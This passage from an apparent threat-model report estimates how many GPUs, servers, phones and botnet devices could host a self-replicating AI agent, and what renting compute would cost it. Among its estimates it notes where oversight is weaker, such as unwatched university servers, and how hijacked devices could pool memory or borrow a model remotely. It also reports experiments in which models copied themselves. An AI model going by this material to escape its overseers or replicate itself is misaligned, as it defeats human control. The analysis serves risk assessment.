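The revenue figure appears to be wrong. The table shows Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the four financial years to January 2026. Epoch AI collected most of the figures, Nvidia (2026) reported the total for the final year, and Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand* gives the compute revenue for the final quarter.

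| Financial year ending | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue only |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $193.7 billion | $162.3 billion |
| Total | $371.5 billion | $314.8 billion |

At the same prices, $371.5 billion buys 9 to 15 million GPUs. About 15 percent of that money paid for networking equipment, the cables and switches that connect GPUs. Excluding that spending lowers the range to 8 to 13 million.

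Accounting for cheaper cards raises the estimated number of GPUs again. A billion dollars buys 25,000 to 40,000 GPUs at the prices Guan and colleagues used, but 67,000 to 100,000 of the older A100s, which cost $10,000 to $15,000 each. Nvidia also sold a weakened chip, the H20, in China for about $12,000. Using a single price range for all four years therefore undercounts the early GPUs and those sold in China.

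### A count by type of chip

Epoch AI avoids this problem by dividing each quarter's revenue among chip models and using a separate price for each. It checked its results against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million, for a total of 6.8 million, close to Huang's 7 million.

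The next table starts from Huang's figures, adds the chips they leave out and brings the count up to October 2026.

| GPUs | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and its Chinese version, from early 2022 | 1 million | About $13 billion of sales at $10,000 to $15,000 each |
| Hopper outside China, to October 2025 | 4 million | Huang's statement |
| Hopper versions for China | 1.5 million | About 1 million H20s in 2024, the rest from later H20 sales and the earlier H800 |
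| Blackwell outside China, to October 2025 | 3 million | Huang's statement |
| All types, November 2025 to January 2026 | 1.3 million | $51.3 billion at $40,000 each |
| All types, February to October 2026 | 5 million | About $223 billion at $45,000 each |
| Total | About 16 million | |

The estimate for the last period is the least certain. *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing* (Digital Citizen) gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue as $75.2 billion in the first of the period's three quarters, and Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the third. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts the third quarter's growth at 21 percent, which implies about $89 billion for the second. If compute made up 82 percent of the three-quarter total, as it did in the quarter to January, compute revenue was about $223 billion. At $40,000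 to $50,000 per GPU, that would be 4.5 to 5.6 million GPUs. Nvidia also began shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, during the third quarter, but did not say how many it shipped or at what price.

A reasonable estimate of the total is 13 to 19 million data-centre GPUs. The total was about 11 million by January 2026, so Guan and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 20 million was too high for the four years it covered. Nvidia has since sold enough GPUs to bring the total into Guan and colleagues' range.

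Subtracting retired GPUs would change the total little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves them in, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and most of the stock is recent. Even if owners had scrapped all 1 million A100s in the table, the total would fall by about 6 percent. Digital Citizen reports that rental prices for A100s and H100s rose in 2026, so owners have good reason to keep them running. Installation delays may matter more. Nvidia shipped roughly 2 million of the 16 million GPUs in the latest quarter, and a chip can take weeks or months to go from a server assembler to a working data centre.

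The total also leaves out smaller data-centre cards such as the L40, which has 48 GB of memory. Epoch AI does not count L40 sales, although one analyst forecast that they would reach $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At perhaps $8,000 each, that would be 250,000 to 375,000 cards. A single L40 can hold the 27B model but not the 80 GB model.

### Figures that do not count GPUs

Sun (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, reported Huang's widely quoted statement that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs and expected to deliver 20 million. Epoch AI concluded that Huang was counting dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, so the real numbers are 3 million and 10 million. The table above has about 9 million GPUs from Blackwell onwards, which is consistent with the corrected forecast.

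Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million "H100-equivalents", a unit of arithmetic speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The total includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia, so it can't be compared directly with a count of Nvidia GPUs.

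Some of those other chips could run an open-weight model if they had suitable software. But Google and Amazon have kept nearly all the chips they design in their own data centres, so counting those chips would add many possible copies of an agent but hardly any new owners.

### From GPUs to separate machines

An intruder who gains full control of a server with eight GPUs has broken into one machine. The server could run eight or more copies of the 80 GB model, but its owner can disconnect all of them at once. An estimate that counts each GPU as a separate host is therefore far too high.

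Nearly all the A100 and Hopper GPUs, about 6.5 million in the table, went into servers rather than desktop computers. If 90 percent are in eight-GPU servers, they fill about 730,000 servers. If the other 650,000 are in smaller servers averaging two GPUs each, they fill about 325,000 more.

Most Blackwell GPUs are in NVL72s, racks in which 72 GPUs work closely together. Epoch AI calls the NVL72 overwhelmingly popular but gives no exact share. If NVL72s hold 80 percent of the 9.3 million newer GPUs, there are about 100,000 of these racks, and the remaining GPUs fill about 230,000 eight-GPU servers.

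That makes roughly 1.4 million machines, or about 1.5 million with a small allowance for newer servers that hold only a few cards. These totals count each rack as one machine. However, an NVL72 rack contains 18 trays, each with four GPUs and its own operating system, so an intruder might control one tray and not the others. Counting each tray separately raises the total to about 3 million.

The count of personal computers already includes an allowance for workstations with large professional cards, such as the 96 GB RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia's revenue from professional graphics was $3.2 billion in the year to January 2026. Even if all of it had come from 96 GB cards at about $8,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 400,000 of them.

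### Who owns the machines

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes about a quarter of the world total to Google, mostly in chips Google designed itself.

Ownership of Nvidia GPUs is less concentrated. Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. In the quarter to October 2026, sales to the largest data-centre operators, which Nvidia classes as "hyperscale", were $60.1 billion, or 56 percent of data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to other AI clouds, industry and enterprises nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, so smaller owners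 may be gaining share.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. The total is 1.2 million, about 44 percent of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold that year.

If the five companies own 55 percent of the 16 million GPUs, everyone else has about 7 million. Chinese companies hold at least 1.5 million of those, not counting smuggled ones. Specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave and AI developers such as xAI hold many of the rest. Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remaining owners.

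Most owners probably have only a few small GPU servers. If these owners hold all 325,000 small servers and average ten each, there are about 30,000 owners. The average is a guess, and the true number of owners could plausibly be anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000.

The number of data centres gives a rough check on how concentrated the large clusters are. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, and that a typical new one, with a capacity of about 20 megawatts, could house about 16,000 H100s. A thousand such sites could hold 16 million H100s. Newer GPUs use about twice as much power, so the actual stock would need around 1,600 of these sites.

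Because ownership is concentrated, the number of machines is a poor guide to how many separate opportunities an agent would have. If a cloud company's security staff find an agent on one server, they can search hundreds of thousands of others for the same signs and fix the weakness that let it in on all of them. A university with two GPU servers may have nobody watching them, but an agent that gets in gains only two machines.

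A server's owner does not always control what runs on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, so more organisations have access to large GPUs than own them. An intruder who takes over a customer's account may be able to use all the servers that customer rents.

### Whether the largest models fit on one server

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three servers with eight 80 GB cards each, but newer servers have more memory. The table shows how many servers or racks would be needed to hold one copy of each of three very large models. The model sizes are 11 percent larger than the weight formula gives at 4 bits, as Kimi K3's real files are. The closed model's size is based on the outside estimate of 5 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

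| Hardware | Fast memory | Ergo, about 610 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 1,560 GB | Closed model, about 2,800 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s or H100s with 80 GB | 640 GB | One server | Three servers | Five servers |
| Eight H200s with 141 GB | 1,128 GB | One server | Two servers | Three servers |
| Eight B200s with 180 GB | 1,440 GB | One server | Two servers | Two servers |
| Eight B300s with 288 GB | 2,304 GB | One server | One server | Two servers |
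| NVL72 rack with GB200s | About 13,400 GB | Room for 18 copies | Room for 8 copies | Room for 4 copies |
| NVL72 rack with GB300s | About 20,700 GB | Room for 24 copies | Room for 12 copies | Room for 7 copies |

Ergo barely fits on the oldest servers, leaving only about 30 GB for text and the inference program's working space. Kimi is slightly too large for a server with eight B200s. A version compressed slightly below 4 bits might fit, with an unknown loss of quality.

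Several servers can share one model by each holding some of its layers. For each token, a server passes only a short list of numbers to the next, usually tens of kilobytes, so an ordinary data-centre network is fast enough for a single agent. Getting control of the servers is harder than getting enough bandwidth, because the agent has to control all of them at the same time, and the model stops if any of them goes offline.

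About 100,000 racks can hold Kimi on their own. If half of the 230,000 newer eight-GPU servers have B300s, those 115,000 servers can too. Owners could combine older servers into perhaps 325,000 groups of two or three, assuming they have enough at the same site. In total, around 540,000 racks, servers and groups could each hold at least one copy of Kimi, compared with almost no personal computers.

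A frontier model that has to keep its own weights would therefore have to run mostly on expensive machines in large clusters. The 24 H100s in three servers cost about $600,000 at $25,000 each, and Epoch AI cites prices of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack. Companies that spend this much on hardware want to keep it in use, so someone would probably investigate if several GPUs suddenly became unavailable. The agent would have a better chance with idle or badly managed equipment, or with servers that somebody rents for it.

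### Servers without GPUs

Market research firms put server shipments at roughly 12 to 14 million a year. Owners commonly keep a server for five or six years, so about 70 million are probably in use, the great majority without GPUs.

A small office server may have 32 or 64 GB of memory. Two-processor servers from the past several years more often have 128 GB to 1 TB, and some database servers have 2 TB or more. Two-processor servers also read memory faster than desktop computers because each processor has six to twelve memory channels instead of two.

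Measured speeds fall well short of the theoretical limits. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, described a two-processor server with 768 GB of memory and no GPU that ran an 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 at 6 to 8 tokens a second. Generating each token requires reading about 37 GB from memory, and the server's memory bandwidth was about 920 GB/s, which gives a limit of 25 tokens a second. The server reached roughly 30 percent of that limit, partly because each processor is slow to read memory attached to the other.

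The next table applies that 30 percent to the reference models, using real file sizes. The speeds are only approximate because the 30 percent comes from a single measurement.

| Two-processor server | Memory bandwidth | 27B model | 80 GB model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, six channels of DDR4 per processor | 280 GB/s | 5 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s | 1 token/s |
| Newer, eight channels of DDR5 per processor | 610 GB/s | 12 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |
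| Newer, twelve channels of DDR5 per processor | 920 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | 46 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |

The 80 GB model suits these servers best. As on a desktop, it runs faster than the 27B model, and a server is much more likely than a desktop to have enough memory for it. Processing input is slower than on a GPU. An input of 32,768 tokens takes about 650 trillion operations, or 11 minutes on a processor that sustains 1 trillion a second. A recent processor with special instructions for AI might take a minute or two. Kimi runs slowly, and only on servers with about 2 TB of memory.

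Unlike office laptops without graphics cards, many ordinary servers are fast enough to include in the count. It is harder to estimate how much of their memory is free. Companies buy server memory to use it, and they often divide one server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers with their own share of the memory. A 512 GB server might run 30 virtual machines with 16 GB each. An intruder who broke into one of them could not run even the 27B model, although the whole server has room for several copies of the 80 GB model.

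No public source shows how much server memory is free, so these figures are guesses. If 60 percent of the 70 million servers have at least 128 GB, about 42 million are large enough for the 80 GB model. If a quarter of those have enough free memory, about 10 million could run it. For the 27B model, 60 million servers may be large enough, and about 20 million could run it if a third of them have 20 GB free.

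Many of these servers also belong to the large cloud companies. According to Synergy Research Group, as reported by longform.social, hyperscale operators have 48 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, while companies' own sites have 32 percent, down from 56 percent in 2018. If servers are divided in similar shares to capacity, companies run about 22 million servers on their own premises.

### Estimates for each group of servers

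The table gives central estimates of capable machines, with plausible ranges in brackets. It counts an NVL72 rack as one machine.

| Hardware | 27B model | 80 GB model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks | 100,000 (60,000 to 130,000) | 100,000 (60,000 to 130,000) | 100,000 (60,000 to 130,000) |
| Servers with eight GPUs | 1 million (0.7 to 1.5 million) | 1 million (0.7 to 1.5 million) | 115,000 alone, plus about 325,000 groups |
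| Small servers with cards of 80 GB or more | 350,000 (0.1 to 1 million) | 350,000 (0.1 to 1 million) | None |
| Small servers with cards of 24 to 48 GB | 300,000 (0.1 to 1 million) | Few | None |
| Servers without GPUs | 20 million (5 to 45 million) | 10 million (2 to 30 million) | 100,000 (0 to 500,000) |

The figure for cards of 24 to 48 GB is a rough estimate for the L40 and similar products, based on about a million cards at three or four per server.

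For the 80 GB model, the central estimate is about 1.5 million machines if only those with GPUs are counted, and about eight times as many, 11.5 million, if ordinary servers are included. Cloud companies know how much free memory their servers have. If they published even a rough average, it would narrow the range more than a better count of GPUs would.

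## Phones, routers and other small devices, and whether they can borrow or share a model

The world has about 21 billion small connected devices and 4.7 billion smartphones, roughly 16 times as many as all Windows PCs, Apple-silicon Macs and servers together. Almost none of them has enough memory for the 27B model. A small device could still take part in an agent's work, either by sending prompts to a model on another machine (remote inference) or by holding one slice of a model that several machines run together. Remote inference works well but needs a capable machine to run the model. Splitting a model works well inside one building but badly across the internet.

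### How many small devices there are

The internet of things (IoT) usually means connected devices other than computers and phones, such as cameras, thermostats and factory sensors. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, counted 21.1 billion of them at the end of 2025, 45 percent of them in businesses. The firm forecasts 39 billion for 2030 (IoT Business News, *State of IoT 2025*, 2025). At that growth rate, about 13 percent a year, the current total would be about 24 billion.

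Much of this growth is irrelevant to AI agents. Transforma Insights expects the largest groups in 2035 to include electronic shelf labels (the small screens that show prices in shops), connected TVs, smart speakers and lighting. A shelf label needs only enough memory to show a price.

TechInsights' *Narrative* forecast 4.7 billion smartphones in use in 2025. ComCom's *Smartphone market* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications regulator, cites Ericsson's figure of more than 7.4 billion smartphone contracts. Many people have two contracts, often on one phone, so counting contracts as phones would overstate the number of phones by more than half.

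### Which models fit

Routers have the least memory of the devices that botnets commonly use. The *8/64 warning* from OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, describes 32 MB as too little for current versions and 64 MB as enough for basic use. It recommends at least 128 MB to run extra software. Cameras and video recorders have similarly little memory, and a Dahua recorder that Mirai could infect had 43 MB.

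TV devices have more memory. Android Authority reported a minimum of 1 GB for devices with Android TV and 2 GB for those with Google TV, the newer version of Android TV. According to 9to5Google, Google's own TV devices range from 1.5 GB in the cheaper Chromecast to 4 GB in the Google TV Streamer.

The average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of memory, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). Phones in use are older than phones on sale, so their average must be lower. That average will probably rise slowly, because memory has become expensive. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) reports that phone makers are settling on 12 GB for high-end phones, 8 GB for mid-range ones and about 4 GB for the cheapest, and that 16 GB is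 becoming less common.

The table assumes that a model can use half of a device's memory, since the operating system and other programs need the rest. It also assumes that a 4-bit model file takes up 4.7 bits per weight, as real files do.

| Device | Memory | Available to a model | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 128 MB | 0.06 GB | 0.1 billion parameters |
| TV box | 2 GB | 1 GB | 1.5 billion |
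| Better TV box or entry-level phone | 4 GB | 2 GB | 3 billion |
| Mid-range phone | 8 GB | 4 GB | 6 billion |
| High-end phone | 12 GB | 6 GB | 9 billion |
| Phone with unusually large memory | 16 GB | 8 GB | 12 billion |

The 27B model needs 19 GB, so on the same assumption a phone would need twice that, or 38 GB. Counterpoint Research mentions flagship phones with up to 24 GB, which is 14 GB short.

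Speed is less of a problem, because a high-end phone can read about 70 GB a second from its memory, enough for a 9-billion-parameter model to write up to 13 tokens a second. But a phone that runs a model continuously soon gets hot, slows down and drains its battery, so its owner is likely to notice.

### What phone-sized models can do as agents

Counterpoint Research says 12 GB is enough to run language models on a phone. That is enough for models that summarise messages, rewrite text or pick the right command in an app. An agent on an unfamiliar system has to plan, write working code and recover from its mistakes over hundreds of steps, and models that fit in 12 GB are much weaker at that.

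Even the larger models that fill a data-centre card struggle. Their typical faults, according to Guan and colleagues, are repeating failed attempts and losing track of which machine they are connected to and which login details they have found. The smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments has 27 billion parameters, three times as many as a 12 GB phone can hold.

Clark's *Import AI 432* describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, to find one kind of configuration mistake on the Windows PC it was running on. The model succeeded only after the developer had written special tools for it and repeatedly refined its instructions with the help of a much stronger model. The developer ran it on a gaming desktop, but a model of that size would fit on an 8 GB phone. The prototype is good evidence that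 a small model can do one narrow job with a lot of preparation, but not that it could find its own way through a network.

If an agent could manage with a 9-billion-parameter model, phones could make up most of the machines able to host it. If one phone in ten has 12 GB of memory or more, which is a guess, about 470 million phones could hold a model of that size. That is nearly ten times the 49 million PCs and Macs that can run the 27B model. Many of those phones would drop out, though, because phone operating systems restrict what apps may do in the background.

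### Botnets with millions of devices and almost no hosts

In late October 2026 Google and other companies shut down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that the manufacturer, Videostrong, installed the malware itself and sold access to criminal groups. Google also took down those groups' servers, and thinks this cut the groups off from at least 10 million other devices. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), the malware was also in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks such networks, told the site that 1.3 million was "highly conservative".

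If the TV boxes have 2 GB of memory each, none of them can run the 27B model alone, because it needs 19 GB. Together they have 2.6 million GB, enough for 137,000 copies, but an estimate based on a botnet's total memory is useful only if the machines can pool that memory, which depends on the network between them.

Google did not say what the 10 million other devices were. If one in twenty was an ordinary PC, and 3 percent of those PCs could run the 27B model (about the same share as among PCs and Macs in general), then 15,000 of the 10 million devices, or 0.15 percent, could run it.

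Kimwolf, another botnet, was larger, but its devices were no better equipped. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that Synthient could see more than 2 million infected devices, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes. As with Mirai, the count depends on the method. CyberInsider reports that the research group XLab saw 2.7 million internet addresses connect to one of Kimwolf's control servers over three days in December 2025, but no more than 1.83 million in a single day. Because home internet addresses change, XLab would say only that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices. Krebs on Security reports that Kimwolf has since broken up into much smaller pieces, after proxy companies fixed the weakness it used to spread.

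Criminals collect such devices for their home internet connections. More than 96 percent of the commands sent to devices in the Kimwolf botnet were instructions to act as proxies, which relay other people's traffic, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs*. A proxy needs an ordinary household IP address and very little memory. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that another proxy network, NetNut, had at least 2 million devices, but it calls such estimates "extremely challenging".

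### Borrowing a model from another machine

A slow home connection is good enough for a remote-inference agent. Its harness sends a text and receives an answer, so the network adds its delay once per request rather than once per token. A text of 32,768 tokens is about 130 kilobytes, and a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters if the answer takes half a minute to generate.

The small device still has to hold the harness. Guan and colleagues' test network included an IP camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor, but these were virtual machines that imitated such devices, so it is unclear whether the worm's harness would fit into the 64 MB of a cheap router.

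The memory of the machine running the model limits how many agents can use it at once. Each request needs its own key-value cache, and all the caches have to fit in the memory left free by the model's weights. In Guan and colleagues' setup, an A100 with 80 GB could handle roughly three requests at once, and a newer Blackwell card with 96 GB roughly six. These figures are estimates used to plan the experiment, not measured results.

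Agents can take turns using a model because they do not need it while waiting for a command to finish. If each agent uses the model half the time, a GPU that handles three to six requests at once can support six to twelve agents.

A smaller model leaves more memory for caches. With the 27B model on an 80 GB card, about 63 GB remain, enough for 30 texts of 32,768 tokens each. Doubleword's estimate of 350 requests alongside a 30-billion-parameter model is higher, but it is based on short texts.

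By these figures, a botnet of TV boxes like XCPE could do little without GPUs. If all 1.3 million boxes ran a harness and needed the model half the time, they would send 650,000 requests at once and need about 108,000 Blackwell cards, or twice as many A100s. Ten Blackwell cards could answer 60 requests at a time. If each request took 30 seconds, every box would get one answer about every seven and a half days. An operator with ten cards would do better to run a hundred or so agents and use the rest of the boxes as relays.

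### What malware with a language model has done so far

The best-documented malware that uses a language model calls one hosted elsewhere. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, which it linked to the Russian group APT28. LameHug sent its requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. That November Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that called Google's Gemini. Bundling a 4-bit version of the Qwen model with LameHug would have added about 19 GB and ruled out most office computers as hosts.

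Some malware has used AI tools that it found on the victim's computer. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, used their victims' AI coding assistants to search for passwords and keys. Those assistants also call models in data centres, so the infected computers needed no special hardware.

Dreadnode's prototype is different because it ran its model on the victim's machine, but it was a research project and nobody found it in the wild. Its developer was interested in Copilot+ PCs because they come with a small model, so malware would not have to include one. Clark points out that most computers have neither such a model nor a chip that runs one well.

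Malware that calls a commercial service does not need a device that can run the model, but it depends on someone's account, which the provider can close. These programs used the model only for a few limited steps, such as composing commands, and did not pursue a task for days. They are evidence that remote inference is practical, but they do not show how long a provider would tolerate thousands of busy agents.

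### Splitting a model across several machines

Small machines can share a model the way servers can, in a chain where each machine holds some of the layers. Ten machines with 2 GB to spare each could together hold the 27B model.

Petals, a research system from 2022, split a model across volunteers' computers over the internet. Its developers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 machines in Europe and North America and got about 0.8 tokens a second. By 2023 they got up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, a smaller model.

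Newer systems mostly link machines in one place. In 2025 the prima.cpp software ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at about 1.5 tokens a second on a handful of home devices, including a phone. The two linked Macs that ran Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 reached 24 tokens a second.

In another test, which Clark describes, the company Exo Labs paired an Nvidia DGX Spark with a Mac Studio. The Spark processed the input and the Mac generated the answer, so each did what it was better at. Processing 8,192 tokens took 1.47 seconds, and generating 32 took 0.85 seconds, or about 38 tokens a second. The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone. However, both machines had to hold the entire 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 16 GB, so this method speeds up machines that can already run the model but doesn't help smaller ones run it.

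| System | Network | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | Internet, two continents | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.8 |
| Petals, 2023 | Internet | Llama 2, 70 billion | Up to 6 |
| prima.cpp, 2025 | Home network | Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.5 |
| Exo Labs, 2025 | Two machines side by side | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38 |
| Two Mac Studios, 2026 | Two machines side by side | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 24 |

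The models and machines differ too much for a direct comparison, but the delay between machines explains much of the difficulty over the internet. The time per token is roughly:

time per token = time to read all the weights + number of machines × delay between them

If ten machines share a model and each is 50 milliseconds from the next, every token spends 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 seconds in transit, including the trip back to the first machine. One stream of text therefore cannot exceed two tokens a second, however fast the machines are. On an office network with a 1-millisecond delay, transit would take only 0.01 seconds per token, and the limit would be 100 tokens a second.

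Reading the weights takes as long as it would on a single machine, because the machines in the chain work one after another. Ten computers that each read 50 GB a second need 0.32 seconds to read the 27B model's 15.9 GB. Sending data between them over the internet brings the total to 0.82 seconds per token, or 1.2 tokens a second. Each machine can work on a different text at the same time, so ten agents could share the chain with little slowdown, though none would run faster than 1.2 tokens a second.

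Predicting several tokens ahead can reduce the delay, because the model can check them all in one trip along the chain. If three were right on average, the limit of two tokens a second would rise to six. Operators can also divide each layer among the machines so that they all read at the same time, but the machines then have to exchange results about twice per layer. With the 27B model's 64 layers and a delay of 50 milliseconds, those exchanges would take more than six seconds per token, so this method is practical only over very fast links.

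A model split across small devices would run very slowly. The 27B model would need about 19 TV boxes with 1 GB to spare each. If each box reads 8 GB a second from memory and the delay between boxes is again 50 milliseconds, generating a token takes about 3 seconds, and a million tokens take 34 days. If each box sustains 30 billion operations a second, processing an input of 32,768 tokens takes at least 50 minutes. Five mid-range phones with 4 GB to spare each would generate about 1.4 tokens a second, still well below the minimum speed of 7.5 used in the count of PCs and Macs.

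### When machines drop out

The chain stops if any machine in it goes offline, so longer chains are less reliable. Suppose each machine has a 5 percent chance of going offline in any given hour. A chain of ten then has a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 10) of running through the hour, and a chain of 19 TV boxes has a 38 percent chance.

When a machine drops out of a chain of ten, its replacement has to fetch a tenth of the weights, about 1.6 GB, which takes 11 minutes at 20 Mbit/s. It must then rebuild its part of the key-value cache. An operator can avoid most interruptions by giving every set of layers to two machines, which raises the chance of getting through the hour to about 97.5 percent but requires 20 machines.

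The 5 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has published a dropout rate for hijacked devices that would suit this calculation. The gap between Kimwolf's 2.7 million addresses and its daily peak of 1.83 million mostly reflects devices that changed address and stayed online, so it cannot be used as a dropout rate. Still, people do switch off TVs and computers at night, and phones move between networks all day.

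### What to add to the count of hosts

Remote inference does not add hosts. A TV box that sends requests to a model running on a data-centre GPU gives the agent another place to act from, and perhaps a household internet address. If the GPU's owner shuts the agent out and no other GPU is available, every device that depended on it immediately loses access to the model. An analyst should therefore count these devices as zero hosts and, if their number matters, report it separately as the agent's reach. A thousand GPUs that each handle three to six requests could support 6,000 to 12,000 agents at a time, however many devices those agents had reached.

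Splitting a model across machines enlarges the pool, because machines that are too small on their own can run it as a group. This matters for the trillion-class model, and the count of servers already includes about 325,000 such groups. For the 27B model the gain is small. Four gaming PCs with 8 GB cards on one office network could hold the whole model in fast memory and write up to 25 tokens a second. About 52 million PCs on Steam have 8 GB cards, but most are the only one in a home. If 5 percent are in a place with at least three others, such as an internet café or a university laboratory, they form at most 650,000 groups. That is a little over 1 percent of the 49 million PCs and Macs that can run the model without help, and an agent would have to control all four PCs in a group to use it.

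## Renting machines instead of hijacking them

An agent doesn't need a hijacked computer if somebody rents one for it. In late 2026, a graphics card that holds the 27B model rents for about $140 a month, and a card for the 80 GB model rents for about $1,000. The 24 GPUs that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs cost about $48,000 a month. Running one small agent is therefore a minor expense, but an operator running a large model, or thousands of small ones, will usually run out of money long before exhausting the world's supply of GPUs.

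The money to rent machines could come from a person who runs the agent, or from the agent itself if it can earn or steal enough. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of agents that spread outside human control.

### Who rents out GPUs

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks rental prices from hyperscale clouds, neoclouds, marketplaces, and aggregators that pass customers on to other sellers, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Hyperscale clouds are the largest companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in GPUs. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, individuals and small firms rent out their own cards, including gaming cards.

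Renting from a specialist can be quick. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises prices from $0.43 an hour, a one-hour minimum rental and a setup time of about 90 seconds. The company takes one to three days to set up a whole physical server.

The price of renting an H100 varies widely by seller. In mid-October 2026, neocloud customers paid $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists AWS's prepaid eight-H100 server at $47.757 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) puts the most expensive eight-GPU servers at about $12.29 per GPU-hour. Narahari writes for Akash, which itself rents out H100s at $2.73, but the range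 is consistent with the other sources.

The next table shows marketplace prices for renting one GPU on 14 November 2026. They come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects prices daily from Vast.ai and a similar company, RunPod.

| GPU | Memory | Cheapest, per hour | Typical, per hour | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $0.10 | $0.20 | 30 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.40 | $0.67 | 39 |
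| GB10 (the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark) | 119 GB | $0.24 | $0.37 | 5 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation version | 96 GB | $1.00 | $1.46 | 15 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | $2.14 | $2.84 | 4 |
| H200 | 140 GB | $1.98 | $4.61 | 13 |
| B200 | 179 GB | $5.98 | $11.26 | 9 |
| B300 | 269 GB | $6.94 | $10.63 | 1 |

The typical price is better for estimates than the cheapest offer, which may be gone within hours. In the week before these prices were recorded, the cheapest offer for one version of the A100 doubled and the cheapest for an A10 fell by 71 percent. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed an H200 at $0.50 an hour, 86 percent below its usual price. It also listed a single RTX 3090 at $0.17 an hour, close to the typical price in November, and a machine with four of them at $0.65 an hour.

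Sellers seldom publish how many GPUs they have free, but their offers give some indication. On 14 November overfeed.news counted only 107 offers for GPUs with at least 80 GB, compared with about 16 million data-centre GPUs worldwide. One offer can cover several GPUs, and the count leaves out nearly all of the large clouds and neoclouds, so the true supply is much larger, though still limited. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported early in the year that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had it would not give it up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Some supply also comes from customers who rented too much. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who see AI start-ups renting out their surplus.

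### What one agent costs

A month has about 730 hours, so the rent for an agent that runs all the time is:

monthly cost per agent = hourly price × 730 ÷ number of agents the machine serves at once

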